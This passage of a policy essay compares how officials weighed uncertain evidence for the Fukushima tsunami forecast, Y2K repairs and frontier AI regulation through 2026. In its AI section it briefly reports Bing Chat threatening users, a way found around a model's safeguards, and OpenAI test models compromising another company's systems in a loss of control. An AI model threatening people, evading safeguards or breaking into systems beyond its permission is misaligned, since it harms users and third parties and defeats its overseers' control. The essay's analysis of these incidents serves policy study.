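The chance for any single plant was lower. The zone was about 800 km long and the expected rupture about 200 km, so a rupture might occur off Fukushima Daiichi about once every 530 years, a chance of about 5% in 30 years. The International Atomic Energy Agency's target for existing reactors is no more than one case of severe core damage in 10,000 years of operation. Even if only one in ten of the resulting tsunamis melted a core, this hazard alone would have caused severe core damage at almost twice the target rate.

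Some seismologists disagreed with the committee, and in 2003 it graded the reliability of its forecast C, or "slightly low". The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022) gives the fullest account of how officials and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), responded to the assessment. In August 2002 the safety regulator asked TEPCO about it. TEPCO consulted one of the seismologists involved, who had objected to the conclusion, and told the regulator that it would treat the problem as a matter of probabilities. The regulator accepted this.

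In 2006 the regulator told all owners to recheck their plants against new guidelines. TEPCO asked an affiliated company to model a tsunami based on the 2002 assessment. Around April 2008 the company reported its estimate that the water could reach 15.707 metres above sea level at the southeast of the site. The main buildings stood at 10 metres, and the original design had assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres. In July Sakae Muto, a senior TEPCO manager, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to examine the estimate instead of starting work on defences. The reactors kept running, and TEPCO did not give the regulator the figure until a few days before the disaster.

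Asking for more study before building a sea wall was defensible, because a wall is expensive and hard to undo, and at one tsunami in 530 years, the chance of one striking during a three-year delay was about 0.6%. But in the meantime TEPCO could have made the buildings watertight or moved emergency generators uphill at much lower cost. The emergency power equipment was on the ground floor or in the basement, so a single flood could disable all of it.

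On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan, cut the plant's outside power. The tsunami then flooded the site up to 5.5 metres deep and disabled the emergency generators. Three cores melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. According to a Supreme Court justice in 2022, there had been no reports of residents dying from radiation, but many people had died during the evacuation.

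### What a forecast obliges people to spend

Evacuees, shareholders and prosecutors went to court, and judges had to decide whether the 2002 forecast was strong enough to require action.

Japan's Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the state did not have to compensate Fukushima evacuees. The majority did not decide whether the tsunami was foreseeable. They reasoned that if the minister had ordered TEPCO to act, it would have built a sea wall designed for the forecast wave, which would probably have failed against the real one. The forecast wave came mainly from the southeast and would have flooded the area around the buildings to about 2.6 metres. The real wave also came from the east and was twice as deep there. In terms of the break-even formula, they thought the likely precaution would have removed almost none of the danger.

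Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. He argued that the law required protection against even extremely rare disasters, that a company's economic interests could not excuse inaction, and that the minister should have acted by July 2003. He read the C grade as a sign that data were scarce, not that the forecast was unreasonable. He thought a careful owner would have made the buildings watertight as well as building a wall. Justice Hiroyuki Kanno objected that no expert seemed to have seriously proposed this before the accident. Miura answered that nobody had published TEPCO's estimate, so experts could hardly have discussed what to do about it.

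A month later, in a shareholder lawsuit, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, about $97 billion. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the judges found "considerable scientific reliability" in the assessment because leading researchers had compiled it. They held that the owner of a nuclear plant must prevent an accident even if the possibility is remote. Fitting watertight doors and walls would have taken about two years, and some were already in place at Fukushima and at other companies' plants, which weakens Kanno's objection.

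The break-even formula supports this ruling. Suppose the defences would have cost 50 billion yen and halved the chance of a 13.3 trillion yen loss. They were worth building if the chance of disaster without them was above 50 / (0.5 × 13,300), or about 0.75%. The forecast implied a chance of about 5% over 30 years of a tsunami that would flood the site. The work would have been worthwhile even if the forecast had only a one-in-five chance of being right, provided that such a flood would usually have caused a disaster.

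Higher courts have since sided with the executives. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former vice-president, Ichiro Takekuro. Prosecutors had charged them over the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients during the evacuation, according to AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025). A criminal court needs stronger proof of fault than a civil one, so this did not settle the shareholders' case. In June the Tokyo High Court overturned the 13.3 trillion yen award. It held that the forecasts were not "pressing data" that required immediate measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). Nuclear Engineering International reports that the presiding judge said TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that it was not enough to justify rapid construction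 work.

The two courts were judging different precautions. hi7664taku's (2025) blog post *Court Denies Responsibility of TEPCO Managers* reports that the High Court thought only stopping the reactors would have prevented the accident, and that the managers needed a credible reason to do that. *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, adds that the judges pointed to the effect of a shutdown on electricity supplies and prices. If shutdown was the only option, it was reasonable to demand strong evidence, as Bradford Hill would have done, but much weaker evidence was enough to justify watertight doors if they would have helped. The High Court's reasoning therefore depends on an engineering judgement about what would have worked, and the District Court had reached the opposite judgement after its judges visited the plant.

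Lower courts continue to follow the Supreme Court's decision on the state's liability. On 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to some of 221 evacuees but rejected the evacuees' claim against the government. According to 张 (2026), in the Xinhua news agency report *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, the court reasoned that regulation would not have prevented the accident.

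Japan's new nuclear regulator is much stricter than the courts. It requires each plant to build backup facilities for severe accidents by a deadline, and a reactor that misses the deadline must shut down. In June 2025 TEPCO dropped its plan to restart one reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant before the others, because that reactor's backup facilities would not be ready until 2029. In 2008 TEPCO had been free to keep its reactors running while it studied the hazard.

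### Two countries that saw the same accident

Germany responded to Fukushima by closing reactors. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. Within four days of the 2011 tsunami, it suspended the extension and ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down for three months. Parliament voted that summer to close eight for good and the rest by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted gas supplies.

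Fukushima provided little new evidence about German reactors, which do not face Pacific tsunamis. The government's reactor safety commission reported in May 2011 that they had larger safety margins than Fukushima's against flooding and loss of power. Merkel said the accident had changed her view because it happened in a technologically advanced country, which is a reason to distrust calculated risks in general. Politics also made the decision to close reactors easier. Many Germans had opposed nuclear power since fallout from Chernobyl reached them in 1986, an earlier government had already passed a phase-out law, and Merkel's party faced an important state election in the month of the accident.

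The government agreed to pay utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation for the early closures. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures cost society €3–8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost power. If the closures cost €5 billion a year and an accident would have cost €200 billion, closing eight reactors was worthwhile only if the annual chance of an accident among them was above 5 / 200, or 2.5%. That is about 1 in 320 for each reactor, far higher than any official estimate.

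The United States kept its reactors open and weighed upgrades one by one. The NRC can order whatever it considers necessary for adequate protection, regardless of cost. For upgrades beyond that, its rules since the 1980s have required a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. The NRC's *Issue 125* lists possible improvements that its staff considered after Davis-Besse lost all its feedwater again in 1985, including more reliable relief valves. In 2012, after Fukushima, the agency ordered portable emergency equipment for all plants and stronger vents for reactors like those at Fukushima.

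NRC staff also recommended filters on those vents to trap radioactive material if operators had to release steam during a meltdown. They estimated the cost at about $15 million per reactor. The filters failed the cost-benefit test, but the staff argued that the extra protection was worth having anyway. The commissioners declined to order them in 2013 and dropped the idea in 2015.

The result of such a test depends heavily on the assumed accident rate. Suppose a $15 million filter would halve the damage from a $30 billion accident. The filter is worth buying if the chance of that accident over the reactor's remaining life is above 0.1% (15 / (0.5 × 30,000)). For a reactor with 25 years left, that is 1 in 25,000 a year. The staff assumed about 1 in 50,000, so the filter fails the test. But five cores had melted at large power stations in about 14,500 reactor-years worldwide, or about 1 in 2,900,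 and at that rate the filter passes easily. The worldwide rate is too pessimistic for American plants because it includes Chernobyl, a Soviet design that no American utility used. The staff's calculated rate may be too optimistic because analysts can overlook links between failures, as TEPCO's designers did when they put the backup power within reach of one flood.

### The five questions

1. **When did the first credible warning come?** In the United States, in October 1975 for small leaks and operator error, and in September 1977 for the exact sequence at Three Mile Island. In Japan, in July 2002, with a figure for the plant itself in 2008.
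2. **When did the first costly action come?** In the United States, after March 1979. In Japan and Germany, after March 2011, although Germany had passed an earlier phase-out law in 2002.
3. **What new evidence arrived in between?** A near miss and then an accident in the United States. In Japan, TEPCO's calculation made the hazard specific to one plant but led only to more study, and the tsunami followed. Germany learned almost nothing new about its own reactors.
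4. **What did the action cost, and who paid?** American utilities and their customers paid tens of millions of dollars for changes at many plants, and the cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. German taxpayers paid €2.4 billion in compensation, and people living near coal plants paid with their health. The price of inaction at Fukushima was far higher. On appeal the shareholders put it at 23.4 trillion yen, according to the judgment published by the Courts of Japan.
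5. **Had anyone already observed harm?** At Three Mile Island, a ruined reactor but no detectable deaths. No tsunami had damaged Fukushima Daiichi before 2011, and no German reactor had caused a comparable accident before the government closed them.

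## The year 2000 computer fault

Anyone could test a computer for the year 2000 fault by setting its clock forward, whereas TEPCO could not test its tsunami forecast. American businesses and government agencies spent about $100 billion finding and repairing the fault. When the date arrived, the failures were mostly trivial. People still disagree about whether the work prevented a disaster or there was never much to prevent.

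### How two digits cause an error

Memory was expensive in early computers, so programmers saved space by storing years as two digits, such as 97 for 1997. Many programs would therefore read 00 as 1900 instead of 2000.

Suppose a customer deposits $1,000 on 1 January 1998 at 5% simple interest. After two years the bank owes 1,000 × 0.05 × 2 = $100 in interest. On 1 January 2000 a program with two-digit years calculates the elapsed time as 00 − 98 = −98 years and the interest as −$4,900, so the account appears to be $3,900 overdrawn. A program that ignores minus signs would credit 98 years of interest instead, and another might reject the date and stop.

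Programs that dealt with future dates went wrong long before 2000. The audit office of the US Congress (GAO, 1997) described a Defense Department system that in 1980 would have wrongly ended the medical benefits of everyone aged 45 or younger. The likely reason is that these people would turn 65 in 2000 or later. At the British retailer Marks & Spencer, a computer ordered staff to throw away new tinned food because its sell-by date fell after 2000.

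A programmer could easily correct a single date by adding the missing digits, or by making the program treat 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and everything else as the 1900s. Finding every date in old, poorly documented software was harder. In *Computer Systems and the Millennium* (1996), the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology told British MPs that a medium-sized company might have 12 million lines of code. Checking them could cost £15 million and occupy 50 programmers for almost three years. Testing could take more than half the effort, because each change might affect eight other functions.

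### Evidence that anyone could reproduce

The same briefing explained how to test a personal computer. The owner set the clock to 11.58 pm on 31 December 1999, switched the machine off and restarted it a few minutes later. Many computers then showed the date as 4 January 1980. Larger organisations ran more elaborate versions. At the US military's Space Defense Operations Center, testers found ten date faults that would have seriously affected its work.

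This evidence was unusually persuasive because managers could watch their own payroll system fail, rather than having to extrapolate from mice or trust a model of the stratosphere. Software owners can now confirm a flaw found by an AI model in a similar way. The deadline was also fixed, so officials could not keep postponing the work as they could with pandemic preparations.

The tests could not show how failures in different organisations would combine. If a factory depends on 100 suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A factory can usually cope with losing one supplier, but if many failed on the same morning, they would compete for the same programmers and spare parts. In June 1998 Senator Robert Bennett, quoted in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999), said he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the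 road" or a worldwide recession. GAO (1998) warned that the fault could ground flights and cut off power.

Nobody knew how many of the world's 30 to 50 billion embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts and pumps, depended on the date. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested that 0.001% would fail. For 30 billion chips, the expected number of failures fell from at least 600 million to about 300,000.

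Officials had very strong evidence that many individual systems would fail but very weak evidence of a national catastrophe. In 1996 the Parliamentary Office called the probability of catastrophe "unknown". Six weeks before 1 January 2000, *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a study for the US Commerce Department, called it unlikely that errors would spread through the whole economy but said that nobody could be certain.

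### From a working group to emergency funding

The White House budget office set up a working group on the fault in 1995. When a House committee surveyed 24 federal departments and agencies in April 1996, only nine had a plan for dealing with it. The General Accounting Office (GAO) added the fault to its list of high-risk problems in February 1997, warning that it could disrupt tax collection and payments to disabled people and veterans. That May, only 21% of the most important systems at the 24 main agencies were ready, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000).

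The largest commitments came in 1998. In February President Clinton created a council under John Koskinen to direct the work, and in April the Senate formed a special committee. In October Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money. By December 1999 agencies reported that 99.9% of their most important systems were ready.

No disaster prompted this spending. Agencies had listed and tested their systems and found the work slower and more complicated than expected. In *What Happened to Y2K?* (Office of International Information Programs, 2000), Koskinen said the federal budget for the problem rose from under $3 billion to $8.5 billion. The budget office's final figure was $8.34 billion.

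Britain's government started with publicity, giving £170,000 in 1996 to Taskforce 2000, a body that warned businesses about the fault. In November 1997 it announced a group of ministers to direct work in the public and private sectors, according to Hansard (1997). Preparing central government's computers eventually cost an estimated £380 million, and a public information campaign another £16 million, according to Hansard's *Millennium Bug*. The Ministry of Defence alone spent about £150 million.

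Brown and Campbell estimated total American spending at about $100 billion, or $365 for each resident. The Gartner Group, a consultancy that sold advice on the problem, put it at $150–225 billion. Estimates for the world ranged from Koskinen's $200 billion to about $500 billion. All these totals probably overstate the cost of the fault itself, because many organisations used the occasion to replace old computers they would have scrapped within a few years anyway.

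### What failed

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, found no serious disruption anywhere but listed hundreds of reported failures, not all of which the committee could verify. A ground station for American intelligence satellites stopped processing data and did not fully recover until 3 January. A system that warns of dangerous winds failed at eight US sites for about two hours. Eight hundred slot machines shut down in Delaware, and a South Korean court issued summonses dated 1900.

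The list is certainly incomplete, because organisations had no reason to publicise a fault they had quickly fixed. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the international centre that collected such reports, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them. But a long power cut or a bank collapse would have been hard to hide.

### Countries that did little

The economist John Quiggin argued before 2000 that the danger was exaggerated, and in *The Y2K scare* (2004) he concludes that most of the money spent specifically on the fault was wasted. His best evidence comes from countries that made little effort. Italy's official body for the problem did not meet until February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the new year. The Senate committee's list includes Italian failures, including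 a court system in Bari that erased its 1999 data, but none was a national emergency. Eastern European countries did even less and also had little trouble.

Defenders offer several explanations. Power and telephone systems in poorer countries often used older equipment that did not depend on dates. Some organisations set their clocks back or switched to manual controls. Many made their repairs late, which cost less because others had already done the research. Koskinen's favourite example was lifts, which engineers tested for about a year before finding that they did not have the problem. Anyone who started later could ignore them. In mid-1999, American chemical manufacturers and the EPA published a guide to the few systems in a chemical plant that were at risk.

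Quiggin replies that Italy was full of computers, and that if copying other countries' research worked, Australia should have copied it too. This is a good argument for Australia, but not every country could have relied on copying, because someone had to test equipment such as lifts first. Italy's experience suggests that much of the later spending elsewhere achieved little, but it is weaker evidence about the early spending, because Italy benefited from that.

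Quiggin also thinks that events in 1999 should have reassured officials. Gartner had forecast that 35% of failures would occur that year and 65%, or about twice as many, in 2000. Since nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. But there could still have been some danger. If one critical failure was expected in 1999, there was a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of seeing none, and about two would still have been expected in 2000. Many organisations had also repaired their systems by then, so the lack of failures was poor evidence of what would have happened without repairs.

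### Waiting for failures

Quiggin would have left all but a few critical systems alone until they broke, an alternative called "fix on failure". Most small businesses did something close to this, apparently without much trouble. In surveys before 2000, more than 70% of companies said they had already had year 2000 errors, and the public had noticed almost none of them.

For the largest systems, waiting would have been reckless. Britain's Department of Social Security had more than 200 mainframe computers, and a typical system of that kind ran on over 100 million lines of code. According to Hansard (2000), the minister Margaret Beckett told Parliament that the Benefits Agency could not have kept paying benefits without repairs. Koskinen said that the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened, and that Los Angeles County believed about 60% of its systems would have stopped. Officials had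 good reason to defend money they had already spent, so these claims may be exaggerated. But programmers had needed years to repair such systems, and could not have done it in the first week of January.

The two sides therefore agree that some systems needed repair in advance but disagree about how many. Managers had personal reasons to repair too much. Quiggin points out that anyone who proposed waiting would get little credit for the savings and most of the blame for a failure, perhaps in court. Koskinen made a similar point in defence of the spending, saying that after a major failure no executive could have answered, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right."

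The break-even formula supports some purchases more clearly than others. Britain's tax authority, the Inland Revenue, spent £30 million on repairs and thought that dealing with a failure could have cost ten times as much. If the repairs removed the whole danger, they were worthwhile at any probability of failure above 30 / 300, or 10%, and for a system that had failed its test the probability was close to 100%. The American total of $100 billion is harder to defend as insurance against a national disaster. If it prevented a possible loss of $1 trillion, roughly a tenth of the country's annual output, the threshold was also 10%, but nobody had a sound estimate of the probability of such a loss.

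### Telling success from a false alarm

If a precaution works, nothing happens, and if the hazard was never real, nothing happens either. Suppose an official thinks before the date that a disaster without repairs is as likely as not, and that repairs would prevent it 95% of the time. After a quiet new year, the probability that the danger was real is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49%.

An official who had paid for repairs and then saw few failures on 1 January 2000 learned almost nothing about how serious the fault had been. The more effective the repairs were, the less anyone could infer from the lack of failures. Supporters of the repairs and those who had thought them unnecessary could therefore both claim that events had proved them right.

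Evidence about what happened without the precaution is more useful. After 1976 it was clear that swine flu had been a false alarm, because most Americans were never vaccinated and did not catch it. The computer fault allows some similar comparisons. Shops that had not installed a free update to their card payment software charged customers twice. In the weeks after the new year, 872 organisations sent Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. Most came from health care providers that had not upgraded their systems. These cases show that the fault was real and that its effects on small users were a nuisance. The record contains no such comparison for big US banks or power companies, because nearly all had made repairs.

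Governments could have learned more from the tests if programmers had recorded what each fault would have disabled and how long the repair took, and if an independent body had added up the results. Australia spent about A$12 billion on its national effort, but the government's only published account of it was a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits. In *Y2K*, written 25 years later, Quiggin still knew of no serious evaluation and thought that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

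The available evidence suggests that repairing large payment, tax and benefit systems was sensible, as was testing a sample of lifts and chips. By late 1999, checking types of equipment that others had already cleared, or urging every small business to act in advance, was much harder to justify.

### The five questions

1. **When did the first credible warning come?** In 1980, when the fault appeared in the Defense Department's benefits system. Warnings of national disruption reached senior officials in the mid-1990s.
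2. **When did the first costly action come?** By 1997, when American organisations were spending about $30 billion a year. Congress approved emergency money in October 1998.
3. **What new evidence arrived in between?** Tests and inventories showed how many systems had the fault and how long repairs would take. The deadline also came closer, which made delay harder to defend.
4. **What did the action cost, and who paid?** About $100 billion in the United States, of which federal taxpayers paid about $8.5 billion. Businesses and other levels of government paid the rest. British taxpayers paid about £380 million for central government's systems.
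5. **Had anyone already observed harm?** Only minor errors, such as rejected credit cards and discarded food.

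## Artificial intelligence from 2023 to 2026

Officials dealing with artificial intelligence don't know what will go wrong or when, whereas programmers repairing the year 2000 fault knew the date and roughly what to expect. In 2023 leading researchers and executives warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. By December 2026 the US government had much better evidence of what AI models could do, but it was spending only about $15 million a year on the centre that tests them. It relied mostly on voluntary promises, although a sudden order in June 2026 led one company to switch off two of its models.

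A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People fear that criminals or hostile states could use such a model to break into computers or make biological weapons, or that a model could act against its developers' wishes in ways they fail to stop. Evidence about one of these hazards may be a poor guide to the others, since a model that is very good at finding software flaws may be of little use for making biological weapons.

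### The warnings of 2023

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who build a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it has the purpose they really want. For decades no machine was capable enough to make the warning urgent. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No major laboratory did. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

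The statement rested entirely on expert judgement. It gave no probability and described no mechanism, so officials could not check it as the MAUD Committee had checked the Frisch–Peierls calculation. The executives' signatures added some credibility, because companies rarely warn that their own product might kill everyone. DuPont, for example, was still denying the evidence against CFCs more than a decade after Molina and Rowland's paper. Sceptics replied that warning about a product's power is also good advertising, and that large companies can bear the cost of regulation more easily than small rivals.

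The British government gave a new taskforce £100 million in 2023. That November, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, and hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries agreed that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI a few days before the summit. It required AI developers to submit the results of their internal safety tests, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, in the first week of his second term. The American testing institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but no company has to follow its advice.

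Expert judgement was therefore enough for two governments to set up testing institutes, and for one of them to demand test results for about a year. Neither government limited what companies could build.

### California's bill and the demand for evidence

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued over "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that caused at least $500 million in damage.

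Opponents of the bill objected that nobody had observed such harm. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, and several colleagues wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of it from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, writing that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

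*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that a standard like this can stop people from gathering the evidence it demands, mainly because companies hold much of that evidence and choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published what had caused it, so outside researchers could not learn from it. If outsiders cannot prove harm without disclosure, legislators who wait for that proof before requiring disclosure may never require it. When an asbestos manufacturer refused to give Selikoff its records, he could use trade union lists instead, but researchers have no equivalent source on a company's unreleased models.

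Casper and colleagues add that some harms are much easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs, which is harder to detect. Standard tests can also mislead. In one review, many tests meant to measure harmlessness mainly reflected a model's general ability.

A good record is also weak evidence of safety when there have been few trials. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. If each flight had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would still have been 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Three years of frontier models without a mass-casualty event are likewise compatible with a substantial annual risk, especially because the models change so quickly that the record of one generation only partly applies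 to the next.

The paper is less convincing on history. It prints three unattributed remarks, about tobacco in 1965, climate change in 1990 and SB 1047 in 2024, and invites readers to guess which is which. The remarks sound alike, but people ask for more evidence in much the same way whether or not the hazard is real. Someone who asked for more evidence about swine flu in 1976, for example, would have been right.

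Casper and colleagues propose holding different kinds of rules to different standards of evidence. Process rules require companies to document, test and disclose what they are doing, while substantive rules limit what they may do. They list 15 goals, mostly of the first type, such as incident reporting and outside risk assessments, and argue that governments can adopt them before knowing how large the danger is. SB 1047 was hard to judge by this standard because it combined both types. Its audits and safety plans would have produced evidence, but the threat of lawsuits could have discouraged companies from releasing some models.

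### The case for waiting

Some good arguments for waiting have nothing to do with protecting an industry. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them. Japanese forecasters at least had past earthquakes to draw on, even though their tsunami forecast was disputed. Officials who use the break-even formula must at least judge whether the probability is above the threshold, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can.

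Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to first establish AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. His firm invests in AI companies, but the point is sound. If a search engine gives a would-be poisoner the same instructions as a chatbot, restricting the chatbot prevents almost nothing, so r, the fraction of the danger that the restriction removes in the break-even formula, would be close to zero.

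AI has also had at least one apparent false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse of the smaller versions. The delay was a minor burden, but a law based on the same fear would have been harder to reverse.

Early rules can also cover the wrong models. SB 1047's $100 million training-cost threshold would have exempted a developer who trained an equally capable model for $50 million, and developers often find such savings. Arrow and Fisher's argument for delaying irreversible commitments also applies here, but only if the danger arrives more slowly than the evidence, and AI models have been gaining dangerous abilities within months.

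The International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts and supported by 30 countries, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may produce useless or unnecessary rules, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave people unprotected. Its first edition, in January 2025, found clear evidence that AI was already contributing to fraud, sexual images made without consent, and child abuse. It found only partial evidence for AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and experts' predictions about these differed widely. The dilemma applies mainly to this second group, because governments have already observed harm from the first.

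### Rules that produce evidence

The two sides of this dispute have moved closer together. Casper and colleagues particularly criticized a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors said that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The critics called the article's four milestones for policymakers unworkably vague, and pointed out that five of the seventeen had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The article's website later added a general notice about unlisted affiliations.

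In 2025 a larger group that included many of the same researchers published a more specific plan and listed members' commercial ties. The group wanted governments to encourage companies to have models tested before release, require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who look for faults. Many companies' terms of service forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which researchers must do to test whether the safeguards work. The group also recommended deciding in advance which evidence would trigger which response, a lesson Neustadt and Fineberg had drawn from the swine flu programme.

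Much of this overlaps with what Casper and colleagues propose. The remaining disagreement is about rules that would stop or delay a model. Bommasani's group would still want strong evidence before imposing them.

In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Fines reach $1 million per violation. The evidence had become somewhat stronger since the veto, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both raised their assessments of the risk that their models could help someone make a biological weapon. But nobody had observed harm on the scale that opponents of SB 1047 had asked about. The new law was also much cheaper for companies, because it dropped the compulsory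 audits and the liability for critical harms. The lower cost probably explains more of Newsom's change of mind than the new evidence does.

The European Union had acted on less evidence. It adopted its AI Act in 2024, and since August 2025 the act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. These duties are binding, but the leading companies had already promised to do similar things, so the extra cost is probably modest.

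### The response to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Such a model could help a hospital find and repair its weak points, or help an attacker find a way in. Anybody with access could check what Mythos did, but the warnings of 2023 could not be checked in the same way.

The White House soon began to reconsider its opposition to safety testing. Its cyber office met technology companies and trade groups to discuss the model, and officials considered having the Pentagon test AI systems before federal, state and local governments used them. Axios noted that many of the ideas had been in the Biden order that Trump revoked. An Axios source said the Pentagon plan was being developed before Mythos, so the model may have sped up a change that some officials already wanted.

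Officials concerned with the economy did not want to delay new models, while security officials feared a major cyberattack. Trump rejected a draft order that would have given the government 90 days to review a model, because he thought it would stifle innovation. The order he published on 2 June allows up to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Developers decide whether to submit a model for classified testing. The order also creates a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share information about software flaws and repair them.

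The agencies responsible for the testing were poorly equipped to do it. One of the three, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials since Trump took office, and the White House had proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million, 70 times CAISI's annual appropriation.

On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the evidence of AI's risks had become "undeniable" and called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders. He wanted the tests to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that the government intervened against Anthropic two days later.

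### The directive of 12 June

The Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff. To comply, the company switched off both models for every customer. It said the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the weakness narrow, said models already on the market posed the same risk, and objected to recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. According to the Wall Street Journal, the government acted after Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House.

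This decision was a costly precaution, though the cost fell on one company and its customers, including allied governments that were using Mythos to find flaws in their own critical systems. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, found the decision baffling because the same administration was relaxing controls on selling advanced chips to China.

On 2 June the government accepted voluntary testing. Ten days later it imposed a binding restriction, apparently because of one reported weakness. If that report alone changed officials' minds, these dates would place the government's evidence threshold within an even narrower range than in the BSE case.

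But other influences on the decision make that inference unsafe. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle between officials and business leaders who had influence with the president. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, but its results had little effect. The Pentagon had also been in dispute with Anthropic since February, when it designated the company a "supply chain risk" for refusing to drop limits on the use of its models in mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge called that designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. The administration's allies deny that the dispute influenced the June directive.

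The legal instrument also mattered. EPA's asbestos ban failed in court despite the agency's enormous record, but the Commerce Department needed only a letter to use its power over exports of sensitive technology. That power was designed for threats from foreign adversaries, and it let the government act on much weaker public evidence than EPA had. A letter is also easier to withdraw than a regulation. The Treasury secretary and Trump's chief of staff soon pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access, and Anthropic was selling a newer public version of Fable by November.

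### The July incident and the appeals that followed

In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. For the first time, officials had a leading developer's admission that it had lost control of a model and that another company had been harmed as a result. The episode demonstrated a hazard for which the evidence had until then come mostly from theory and laboratory tests.

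The incident came up at a House hearing the same week. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said the loss of control showed how urgent CAISI's work was. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that the centre could use more money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing its test results. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

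CAISI meanwhile had no permanent director. The White House had removed its first choice, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

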